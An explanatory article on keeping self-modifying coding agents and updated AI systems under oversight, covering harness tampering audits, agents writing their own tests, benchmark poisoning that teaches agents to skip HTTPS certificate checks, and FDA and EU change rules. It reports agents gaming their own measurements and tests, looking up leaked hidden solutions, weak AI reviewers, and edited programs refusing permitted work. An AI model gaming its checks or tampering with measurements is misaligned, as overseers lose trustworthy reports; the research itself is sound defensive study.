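In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into an instruction, and the agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that contains one agent that does the tasks and another that makes the edits, and it can rewrite either. In the main experiments, it did not control the scoring or the choice of parents.

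On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the earlier system's result. Outside programming, their accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from zero to 71% on new papers, compared with 63% for an agent designed by people. The first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The hyperagents also gave themselves a permanent memory and a way to track their performance, so an inspector would have more to check than in the original program.

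The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison published in 2025, likewise solves coding problems and edits its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues class it as *hill-climbing*, a search for immediate gains. Such a search can get stuck when every available edit lowers the score, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its weaker agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a newer system, Live-SWE-Agent, that edits its own tools while it works on a task. This leaves no obvious time to inspect the new version before it runs.

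### Planting bad edits to test the reviewers

If people can't read every change, an AI reviewer might be able to. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, measured how well this works. They define *harness tampering* as edits that make a system look better without making it more capable, or that break rules such as those on permissions or record-keeping. In one of their examples, two lines in a long and otherwise harmless change replace the measured accuracy with a fixed 1.0 just before the program saves it. Their definition doesn't depend on what the agent intended or on whether the edit raised its score.

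Nobody knows for certain which edits in real runs are bad, so the researchers planted some. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had a language model insert pairs of edits. Both edits in a pair sat in the same place and seemed to do the same job, but only one broke a rule, so an auditor couldn't succeed by recognising the style of planted code. The auditor had to judge lines that the researchers pointed out in one test, and find the bad edits itself in the other.

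| Auditor | Correct about lines it was shown | Bad edits found | Planted good edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |

Guessing gives about 50% in the first column. The trained Qwen model found nearly as many bad edits as the best auditors did, but it also flagged four out of five good edits.

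The auditors were much worse at explaining what was wrong. Even GPT 5.6 Sol both found the bad edit and named the kind of rule it broke in only 61% of cases, so a person would still have to investigate many correct alarms. Sabotaged research code may be even harder to audit. On Auditing Sabotage Bench, a collection of nine machine-learning codebases with sabotaged versions, the best AI auditor's first proposed fix was right 42% of the time, compared with 38% for people with AI help.

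### What the flag rates mean

Wang and colleagues then audited real runs that other researchers had released. They used GPT 5.6 Luna because running it on the test of finding bad edits cost about $8, compared with $244 for Sol. Luna flagged at least one edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and in 73.6% of the hyperagents' rounds.

These figures don't mean that most rounds contained tampering. If 100 of 1,000 edits were bad, Luna would catch about 75 and miss 25 at the rates in the table. It would also flag about 57 of the 900 good edits, so 43% of its 132 alarms would be false. If only ten of the 1,000 edits were bad, about 90% of its alarms would be false.

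The headline figures are even harder to interpret because they count rounds, and one round can include many edits. A single false alarm is enough to mark the whole round. If a round contains $n$ good edits and Luna wrongly flags each with a probability of 6.3%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

$$
1 - (1 - 0.063)^n
$$

This is 48% for ten edits and 62% for fifteen. A run with no tampering could therefore produce a figure close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's if its rounds typically had about fifteen edits that Luna might question.

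That is an extreme reading. The planted good edits closely resembled bad ones, so Luna may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. It also misses a quarter of the bad edits, which lowers the figures. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the published rates use its raw counts, so they are best read as the share of rounds that someone should look at. Comparisons between systems are also hard to interpret. Luna flagged only 18.3% of the rounds from AFlow, which searches for better ways to combine calls to a language model, but this may be partly because AFlow made smaller changes.

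The findings are also less alarming than the word "tampering" suggests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned how the system recorded results, which could include careless logging. In the hyperagents, 59% concerned code that measures results. The official scoring stayed fixed, so these edits presumably affected measurements the agents made for their own use, although bad measurements could still mislead the agents in later rounds.

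Flagged edits often lasted, and some from the first ten rounds were still present in the final agents after 80 to 100 rounds. On average, the best final agent had 3.5 findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in the hyperagents. These counts can include false alarms, which persist just as real faults do. Still, it makes sense that flagged edits last, because each child starts with all of its parent's code and nothing in the process removes an edit that doesn't hurt the score.

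### Tests that the agent writes for itself

The agents described so far were judged by an outside benchmark. Many jobs don't have one, so the agent has to write its own tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. The researchers had seven language models write programs that play five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, a model could edit both its program and the tests used to judge it. The researchers separately measured how well the program played under conditions the model couldn't see, such as a version of the game that sometimes repeats the program's previous move.

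In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but in 15 of them it played worse than a player making random moves. Some models never found a good strategy, while others found one and then lost it. In one run of the game Breakout, the true score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program kept passing nearly all of its own tests.

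Stricter rules for the tests didn't solve this. One rule stopped a model from weakening its tests, but a model can make its tests harder and still test the wrong thing. Another rule required each new program to beat a trivial one. Under either rule, four of six models ended with lower Breakout scores than under no rule, although with only three runs per model, chance could account for much of the difference.

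Guo and colleagues also derived a limit on any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see:

$$
\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of rejecting a harmless update, $\beta$ is the probability of accepting a harmful one, and TV measures, from 0 to 1, how much the visible evidence differs between the two cases. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 40% or more. The formula doesn't give the size of TV in practice, but it does imply that a cleverer gate can't compensate for tests whose results look the same whether the program has improved or deteriorated.

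### An acceptance test the agent can't see

Their remedy, called SEAL, leaves the agent's tests in place but takes the final decision away from them. Before each update, the current program and the proposed one both play a set of hidden games. If their average scores are $b$ and $c$, SEAL accepts the new program when:

$$
c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\; \rho\,|b|)
$$

Scores vary by chance, so $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set how much worse the new program may score. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the update. If SEAL rejects it, the harness restores the previous program and its tests.

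On Breakout, all six models compared did better with SEAL than without protection. Gemini-3-Flash improved most clearly, from 7.9 to 30.0, about the level of a human player. Keeping the scores hidden seemed to matter too. In a version that revealed them to the agent, five models did worse than with SEAL and none did better. The largest drop was from 35.1 to 12.7, but individual runs of that model varied widely.

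Much of the benefit may come from restoring the old program when an update is rejected. In a smaller experiment on Breakout, every method got the same number of proposed updates. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with a gate that restored the old program based only on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. The hidden games added relatively little here, although they made a larger difference in the main experiment.

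SEAL can't supply good proposals. In Pong, two of four models stayed at −21, the lowest possible score, with or without SEAL. It can also accept a harmful update, because the hidden games are only a sample. In one run, it accepted an update that raised the program's score on the hidden games from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered its true score from 17.6 to 13.8.

The allowance for chance creates another weakness. Suppose SEAL accepts any program that scores at most 10% below the current one. A program that starts at 20 points and loses the full 10% with each update would fall to about 7 points after ten updates. An occasional comparison with the original version would reveal the loss, as in the ten-task example above.

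### Old scores that keep an unsafe version running

An update can also correctly pass every test and become unsafe later. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with programs that must check permissions before they act. The original program checked on every request. AI editors then tried to make it more efficient, for example by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changed. This was safe under the existing rules, and the more efficient programs passed all the tests.

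The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could also depend on someone higher up. If that person withdrew it, the user's token stayed the same, and a program that had stored the earlier answer kept acting without permission. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now took unauthorised actions, while the original program still worked correctly. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by refusing permitted work instead.

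New tests exposed the fault immediately, but this didn't always stop unsafe programs from being selected. Another experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and managing the archive, together with another open-source system. In 22 of 48 histories, an unsafe program stayed selected through 100 rounds of editing, even though the archive also contained a correct one. The system still ranked programs by their scores under the old rules.

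Rescoring the archive with the new tests fixed all 48 histories, as far as those tests could show, before any editor wrote new code. Three of the 48 selected programs were still unsafe on a separate set of tests that combined events in other ways, compared with 25 when the search continued with the old scores.

When the researchers used the new test to recheck only the parent before each edit, the system stopped building on unsafe code but kept running unsafe programs. Rechecking the program about to run solved the problem on the main tests, even when the parent was unsafe.

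### When every version fails

A gate can also reject every proposed repair and leave users with an unsafe program without their realising it. Suppose the running program fails a new test, and so do both proposed repairs. Many systems would reject the repairs and keep running the program that just failed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave two editors 42 failed programs each. In 14 cases, both of an editor's proposed repairs also failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while switching back to the original made them all safe.

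The original program was also a better starting point for repairs than the failed one. After six rounds, editing the failed program left 14 of 42 programs unsafe, while editing the original left one. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, one of the three editing models. Another, Devstral 2, repaired its programs from either starting point.

These precautions didn't cancel the benefits of self-improvement. With full testing, or with a rule that returned to an earlier version only if it passed the current tests, the final programs were all correct and cost over 43% less to run than the original. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the savings for a program that runs only briefly. If no version passes, the rollback rule stops the program until one does, which is unacceptable for some services.

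Going back to the original works only if the original was good. The permission checker's original was correct by design, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent solved a fifth of its SWE-bench tasks. The researchers also supplied new tests when the rules changed. An operator who hears about such a change a month late will run the unsafe version for that month, because it still passes every test the operator has.

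## Coding agents corrupted by the tests they learn from

Some of the tests in the previous section were too narrow or out of date, but nobody designed them to do harm. Developers often use benchmarks written by strangers, though, and a self-modifying agent rewrites itself to score better on them. In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno asked whether an outsider who supplies only a benchmark can make later versions of a clean agent write insecure code on unrelated tasks. In their experiments, the outsider does not change the agent's code, its language model or the tasks that users later give it.

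### A benchmark that rewards skipping a security check

When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, the site sends a certificate that a recognised authority has signed to confirm the site's identity. Python's standard tools check this certificate by default. If a programmer turns the check off, the connection is still encrypted, but an attacker on the network can pose as the site.

Turning off certificate checking can be legitimate, since private test servers often use self-signed certificates, which no authority has confirmed. The main poisoned benchmark used such servers and rewarded agents for skipping the check. Each task looked reasonable on its own, but harm follows if the agent makes a habit of skipping the check and later does so on the open internet.

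Roesner and Kohno let agents rewrite themselves for several generations on either this benchmark or a clean version that didn't reward skipping the check. Each agent then solved ten new tasks three times each, for 30 solutions per agent. The tasks involved ordinary public sites with valid certificates. Code that skips the check works normally on an honest site, so testing whether the programs worked would not have revealed the fault.

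They tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents, the three self-rewriting systems described above. The weights of the language models never changed.

| Agent | Language model | Insecure solutions after each poisoned run | Insecure solutions after each clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 | – |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
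| Darwin Gödel Machine, with changed instructions | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with changed instructions | gpt-oss-120b | 0/30, 0/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with changed instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0/30, 0/30 | – |

A single agent writes all 30 solutions in a run, so each run counts as only one test of whether a benchmark can corrupt an agent, and there were few runs. The Sonnet run on SICA had no clean counterpart. Without it, all four poisoned runs on SICA and Hyperagents produced a faulty agent, and none of the four clean runs did. If the benchmark made no difference, all four faulty agents would come from the poisoned runs only once in 70 times, so the benchmark very probably caused the fault. The attack's success rate is much less certain. An attack that worked only 60% of the time would still succeed in all five poisoned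 runs on these two systems about 8% of the time.

### How the habit got into the agents

SICA and Hyperagents acquired the fault as a written instruction on how to handle HTTPS connections, which the part of each system that makes the edits gave to the part that writes code. This took one to three generations in the four runs for which Roesner and Kohno give the timing.

Some of these instructions sounded reasonable. One told SICA to skip the check for self-signed certificates, which is roughly what the benchmark required. But when a later task used a valid public certificate, the agent skipped the check anyway and said self-signed certificates made this necessary.

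The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to corrupt. Its original instructions call for general improvements and discourage ones that suit only particular tasks. This hindered the attack, although the instructions weren't written for security. The attack worked only after Roesner and Kohno replaced some of the instructions with ones that encouraged building tools for recurring kinds of problems, including tools that write ready-made code.

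Even then, it worked with only one of the three models. Qwen wrote a tool that produced insecure code and used it in nearly every solution. In one of its two runs, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that skipped the check by default, but the agent never used it on the new tasks. Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that looked for the right certificate or skipped the check only on request. The same model wrote insecure code in every solution with the other two systems, so a buyer can't judge an agent's resistance from its language model alone.

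A weaker model may be too weak for the attack to work, but that doesn't necessarily make it safer. None of the open models that Roesner and Kohno tried could run Hyperagents, because they produced only empty or broken edits.

Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine also accidentally left the hidden tests and reference solutions in each task's version history, and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes looked them up. Roesner and Kohno found the leak, which the Hyperagents team confirmed, and closed it before the main experiments. The leak may also have affected the Hyperagents Polyglot scores reported above, although the older models used there may never have exploited it.

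### How far the fault spreads

The researchers tested whether the seven corrupted agents had learned to skip the check only on tasks that look like the benchmark. They gave the agents five tasks in which the web connection was incidental, such as installing a package or finding a city's coordinates. Of 105 solutions, 101 were insecure when the description mentioned HTTPS, and 92 were when only the web address showed HTTPS. The original agents wrote no insecure solutions to these tasks.

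Putting a security word in a task's name didn't reliably help either. The Hyperagents version running on Sonnet 4.5 still skipped the check in a function called `secure_fetch`.

Another benchmark involved signed data tokens. A server should check the signature because anyone can forge an unsigned token. After one poisoned run on each system, the Darwin Gödel Machine skipped this check in 43 of 48 solutions, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15. A third benchmark rewarded an unsafe way of loading configuration files. The poisoning worked fully only on the Darwin Gödel Machine, while the other two systems often used a method that was safer but still risky.

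Faults that aren't common programming habits were much harder to plant. The researchers tried to make agents add a hidden option that returned every record in a database, including secret ones. This worked in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, where 12 of 30 solutions contained the option. SICA and Hyperagents correctly identified the missing option as the reason they were failing the benchmark, but they didn't turn it into a general rule in the few generations tested.

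All the poisoned benchmarks were small, and every task in them encouraged the same fault. A real attacker would more likely slip a few bad tasks into a large, reputable benchmark, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether that would work. Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of documents can poison a language model, but that doesn't answer the question, because their attack changes the model's weights during training. In Roesner and Kohno's attack, the agent has to notice a pattern in its failures and write it down as advice, which is less likely if most of its failures have other causes.

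### What SICA's reviewers approved

SICA chooses which version to build on by a formula that Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, give as:

$$
U = 0.5\,s + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)
$$

Here $s$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $c$ is the cost per problem in dollars, and $t$ is the time per problem in seconds. Suppose two versions both cost \$2 and take 120 seconds per problem, so the last two terms add up to 0.35. A version that skips the certificate check and passes every test gets 0.85. One that keeps the check and passes two tests in five gets 0.55. SICA would build on the version that skips the check, because the formula has no term for security.

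SICA also has a review committee of three language-model judges, each with different instructions, that assesses every proposed change before the system makes it. In the runs with Qwen, all three judges endorsed skipping the check in every case. They treated skipping it as a way to raise the score, and their objections were about complexity and testing.

In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent making the edits described its own change as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The committee asked only for simpler wording. Nothing in the procedure required anyone to act on the warning, which was correct, and the unrestricted instruction stayed in the final agent.

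Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, also running on Qwen, and told it to veto any change that raised a security problem. In the first generation, it approved the change to skip the check. It acknowledged that this seemed to weaken security, but argued that the change applied only to test environments, where strict checking would make the agent fail. About half of the solutions to the new tasks were then insecure. In the next generation, the reviewer vetoed the change because it traded security for a better score, and all the solutions were secure.

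It instead required trying a verified connection first and falling back to an unverified one if that failed. Taken literally, this rule is still unsafe, because an attacker can make the first attempt fail by presenting a false certificate, and the program will then connect to the attacker without checking the certificate. The new tasks used legitimate sites with valid certificates, so they might not have exposed this weakness.

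A veto that the harness enforces regardless of the benchmark score would be more reliable. Roesner and Kohno suggest this but didn't test it. The agent would lose some points on benign benchmarks that use test servers, and the veto would still depend on the reviewer recognising the problem. An attacker may also be able to exploit an agent that learns its own security rules. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a real attack can teach an agent a rule so broad that the agent refuses legitimate actions.

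Robeyns and colleagues put more weight on people watching the system. SICA has a web interface showing everything the agents do, and a separate language model that can stop an agent if it goes off course. They considered this strong protection as long as the weights stay fixed. The poisoning experiments don't test that claim, because nobody was using the interface to block bad changes. But a person reading the proposals would have to recognise that a plausible fix for failing tests was a security fault, which the committee failed to do.

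### Whether more self-improvement removes the fault

If the owner notices a bad benchmark and replaces it, the agent might lose the habit as it continues to rewrite itself. Roesner and Kohno took one corrupted agent from each system and continued its self-improvement on four different benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were insecure afterwards.

| Benchmark used for further self-improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
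|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with one certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark designed to penalise this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark did nothing because it didn't penalise skipping the check, so the agents had no reason to remove the instruction or tool.

The failure of the general security benchmark is more worrying, because Robeyns and colleagues had suggested adding safety tests to the set that SICA is judged on. The benchmark scores code for correctness and security, and the researchers had added a task about certificates. But that task never mentioned HTTPS, and the program received the web address only when it ran. The agents avoided the faulty instruction or tool about half the time and passed, so they had little reason to remove it. On tasks that did mention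 HTTPS, they still skipped the certificate check.

This doesn't rule out Robeyns and colleagues' suggestion. The researchers used the security benchmark after the damage was done, but a developer could run safety tests alongside an outside benchmark from the start. Roesner and Kohno similarly recommend internal tests for properties that the agent must keep whatever else it learns. Those tests would need to cover the right situations, which is hard to ensure for a fault that nobody has thought of.

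The fourth benchmark worked much better because its designers knew what the fault was and which words triggered it. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept part of it but limited it to tasks that involve self-signed certificates, and then wrote secure code in all 30 solutions. The Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool but kept the old one, which it still used in eight solutions. An owner who knows this much about the fault could also search the agent's files for the instruction and delete it by hand.

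### Compared with Thompson's compiler

In both attacks, a later version of the program can insert faults into other people's software even when the starting version is clean. Removing the original cause, the altered source code or the poisoned benchmark, isn't enough to stop this. A scan of the language model would find nothing, because its weights haven't changed.

An outsider who poisons a benchmark needs less access than Thompson, who had to install his own executable as the official compiler, but also has much less control. Thompson's compiler always inserted the backdoor he had chosen, whereas the effect of a poisoned benchmark depends on the model, the harness and the improvements the agent happens to propose. To exploit a skipped certificate check, an attacker would also have to find a program that the agent had written and intercept its connection to a site.

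The compiler also reinserts its backdoor, whereas the agents' instruction stays only because nothing removes it. Deleting the instruction should therefore fix the problem, unless the agents have stored the same advice elsewhere or are still learning from the bad benchmark.

The most useful difference from Thompson's backdoor, for an inspector, is that the corrupted agents' fault is in readable text. Thompson called his backdoor too "blatant" to escape notice for long while it was still in the compiler's source. Wheeler's method of compiling twice wouldn't work on the agents, though, because two runs produce different code even with the same model and benchmark, so there is no single correct result to compare with.

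Ordinary code analysis would have caught the certificate fault in the agents' programs. Astral's *suspicious-unverified-context-usage (S323)* documents a rule that flags a common Python command for connecting without verification. rastray's *RSTR-NET-002*, which rates the problem as high severity, describes a rule for the form in Roesner and Kohno's Hyperagents example, where the program creates a normal secure connection and then turns off its checks. Both rules only look for particular settings in the program's text, so Cohen's limit doesn't apply.

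Such a scanner would also flag code that skips the check for a good reason, such as the poisoned benchmark's own sample solutions. A developer might dismiss those warnings because the test servers do use self-signed certificates. Programmers can often avoid skipping the check by telling a program to trust one particular certificate, and rastray deliberately doesn't flag code that does this.

The owner of a coding agent needs to scan every program the agent writes, as well as the agent's own code. In SICA and Hyperagents, the fault was a sentence of advice inside a prompt, and a tool that looks for insecure commands may not flag it. The insecure command appears when the agent writes a program for a user.

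## Medical software and hosted models that change after approval

Hospitals and companies that use someone else's AI system often can't check its files for changes, as the owner of a self-rewriting agent can. They depend on the supplier to tell them about updates or need a way to detect updates themselves. Medical regulators have detailed rules for changes that a manufacturer declares in advance. Suppliers that rent out language models over the internet may not announce changes, but researchers have developed a statistical test that customers can use to detect them without the supplier's help.

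### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining the model inside a device can be such a change. In December 2022, Congress created an exception that lets FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again.

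The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. FDA's 2024 edition under the same title explains them in detail:

- The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes and how the device should perform after each one. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same ones.
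- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data out of training. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record this and not release the version.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of all of them.

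In effect, FDA approves the criteria an update must meet, and the manufacturer checks whether each update meets them. FDA doesn't see each update before its release. If the manufacturer later applies for another change, it has to summarise the updates made under the plan, but FDA doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. The arrangement therefore depends on the manufacturer being able to measure the effect of a change and reporting the results honestly.

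The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan can face legal action. The law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seize it.

### Retraining an X-ray classifier

One of FDA's hypothetical devices checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Suppose the original version flags 90% of misplaced tubes (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 12% of correctly placed ones. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms by retraining the model on new X-rays. Its plan allows this if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity drops by no more than three percentage points, to 87%.

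The retrained version wrongly flags only 8% of correctly placed tubes, but its sensitivity on the test images is 89%. That is above 87%, but the test images are only a sample, and the true sensitivity could be lower. A common approach is to require that the lower end of a confidence interval be above the limit:

$$
s - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} \ge 0.87
$$

Here $s$ is the sensitivity in the test and $n$ is the number of test images with a misplaced tube. If $n$ is 400, the left side is 86.4% and the new version fails, but if $n$ is 1,000, it is 87.4% and the version passes. The protocol should therefore fix the number of images in advance. Otherwise the manufacturer could keep adding images until the version passes by chance.

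Suppose the manufacturer releases this version and retrains it a year later. The new version's sensitivity is 88% on 1,000 new images, with a lower limit of 86.3%. If the plan compared it only with the previous version, whose sensitivity was 89%, the minimum would be three points lower, at 86%, and the new version would pass. It fails when compared with the original. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. This prevents the kind of gradual decline that SEAL can miss.

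Manufacturers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The retrained version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The manufacturer also had to check that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients, since a good average can hide a decline in a small group.

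### What falls outside a plan

The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress in their summary of the August 2025 guidance that a plan covers only the changes it specifies, and only if the manufacturer makes them exactly as specified. For example, if the manufacturer also trains the feeding-tube software to find collapsed lungs, it needs new permission, even if the new function is as accurate as the old one.

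The FDA gives several similar examples. A company can't use its plan to turn a skin-lesion tool for doctors into one for patients, because this creates risks that the plan didn't address. It also can't switch to a heat-sensing camera if the plan covers only ordinary cameras. In another example, a manufacturer retrains a monitor that detects when a patient's condition becomes unstable, and finds that it can now predict this too. The manufacturer needs new permission before claiming that the device makes such predictions.

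A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In FDA's example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different method for deciding which answers are right. This probably requires a new application, because FDA approved the change on the understanding that the manufacturer would test it in a particular way.

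Manufacturers usually need FDA's permission to change the plan itself, too. This prevents them from lowering their own pass mark after a disappointing test, which the agents that wrote their own Atari tests were free to do.

The FDA is more cautious about updates that software makes without human review. It will consider plans that include these updates, but suggests setting clear limits on what they can change and discussing them with the agency first.

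### How widely manufacturers use these plans

According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024 had a change control plan. More than half of the 28 were radiology devices. The share may have risen since then, because FDA didn't issue its final guidance on these plans until December 2024. The figure doesn't measure how many manufacturers have made a change under their plan.

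By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning. *AEGIS*, which proposes its own system for monitoring them, reports that manufacturers generally leave the models in these devices unchanged after approval. But even an unchanged model can become less accurate if a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients.

*AEGIS* criticises the existing framework for having no systematic way to respond when this happens. FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture a gradual decline, because a decline isn't an event that anyone has to report. Suppose the feeding-tube software used to miss 10% of misplaced tubes and now misses 15%. A radiologist who notices one missed tube can't tell whether it is part of the increase or one of the misses FDA accepted when it approved the device. To detect the increase, someone has to collect many cases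 and calculate the rate.

The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices, and its guidance suggests that they consider when to return to an earlier version. But outsiders may find it hard to check results for particular groups of patients. Only 26 of the 168 public summaries for the 2024 devices reported patients' race or ethnicity.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in that assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt.

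The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of these changes must be. "We will retrain the model on new data" describes a future change but leaves out the pass mark that makes an FDA plan useful. The EU's separate law on medical devices has no exact equivalent of "substantial modification", so a manufacturer may have to assess the same update in two ways.

It may be some time before there is much practical experience to settle these questions, because the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for some systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

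The US and EU arrangements both rely on the manufacturer to recognise when a change falls outside its plan. If the manufacturer wrongly decides that a change is covered, the regulator may not hear about it until something goes wrong.

### A yearly audit of a system that changes weekly

Illinois' SB 315 instead requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to have an independent audit every year starting in 2028.

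A yearly test of the system itself would soon be out of date. Suppose a developer updates its system every week, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of at least one such fault in the 52 weeks between audits is $1 - 0.99^{52}$, or about 41%. A fault that nobody else notices will stay in use for about six months on average before the next audit.

An auditor can learn more about those 52 versions by examining how the developer handles updates. Suppose the developer skipped a required safety test for five of the year's updates. An auditor who picks ten updates at random and checks their records has about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the five. This works only if the records are complete and the developer can't alter them afterwards. Even then, the records can show only that the developer ran its tests, not that the tests were good enough.

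Company directors may also have a legal reason to ask about updates between audits. Stanford Law School's post on self-rewriting systems argues that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware could be liable if they make no good-faith effort to ensure that major risks are reported to them. A claimant would have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness. The post acknowledges that no court has yet treated the safety of self-improving AI as a risk that boards must monitor in this way.

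### What changed in ChatGPT in 2023

Customers who rent a model often have no plan or audit to rely on. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early attempt to measure unannounced changes. The researchers gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. One task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime (divisible only by 1 and itself). GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that the model had become much worse.

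Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the study were prime. GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, so it may have been bad at recognising primes all along and only changed its usual guess. They thought the study had confused a model's *behaviour* (what it does when asked) with its *capability* (what it is able to do).

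They had a similar objection to the coding test. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but the newer version often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. The test didn't remove these marks or check whether the code was otherwise correct.

The criticism is right about capability, but the change in behaviour could still matter to customers. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have had to fix a fault in June, whether or not the model had become worse at programming.

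### Model equality testing

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model with the same settings. The test doesn't require judging whether the answers are good.

The customer collects one set of answers from the service and another from a reference. If the developer has published the model's weights, the reference can be a copy of the model that the customer runs. To find out whether a service has changed, the customer can use answers saved earlier as the reference.

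The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt. In the version that worked best, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token, scaled so that identical answers score 1. If $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ between two answers from the service, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ between one of each, the estimated distance is:

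$$
D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}
$$

If the same model produced both sets, each answer should be about as similar to the answers in the other set as to those in its own, so $D$ should be close to zero.

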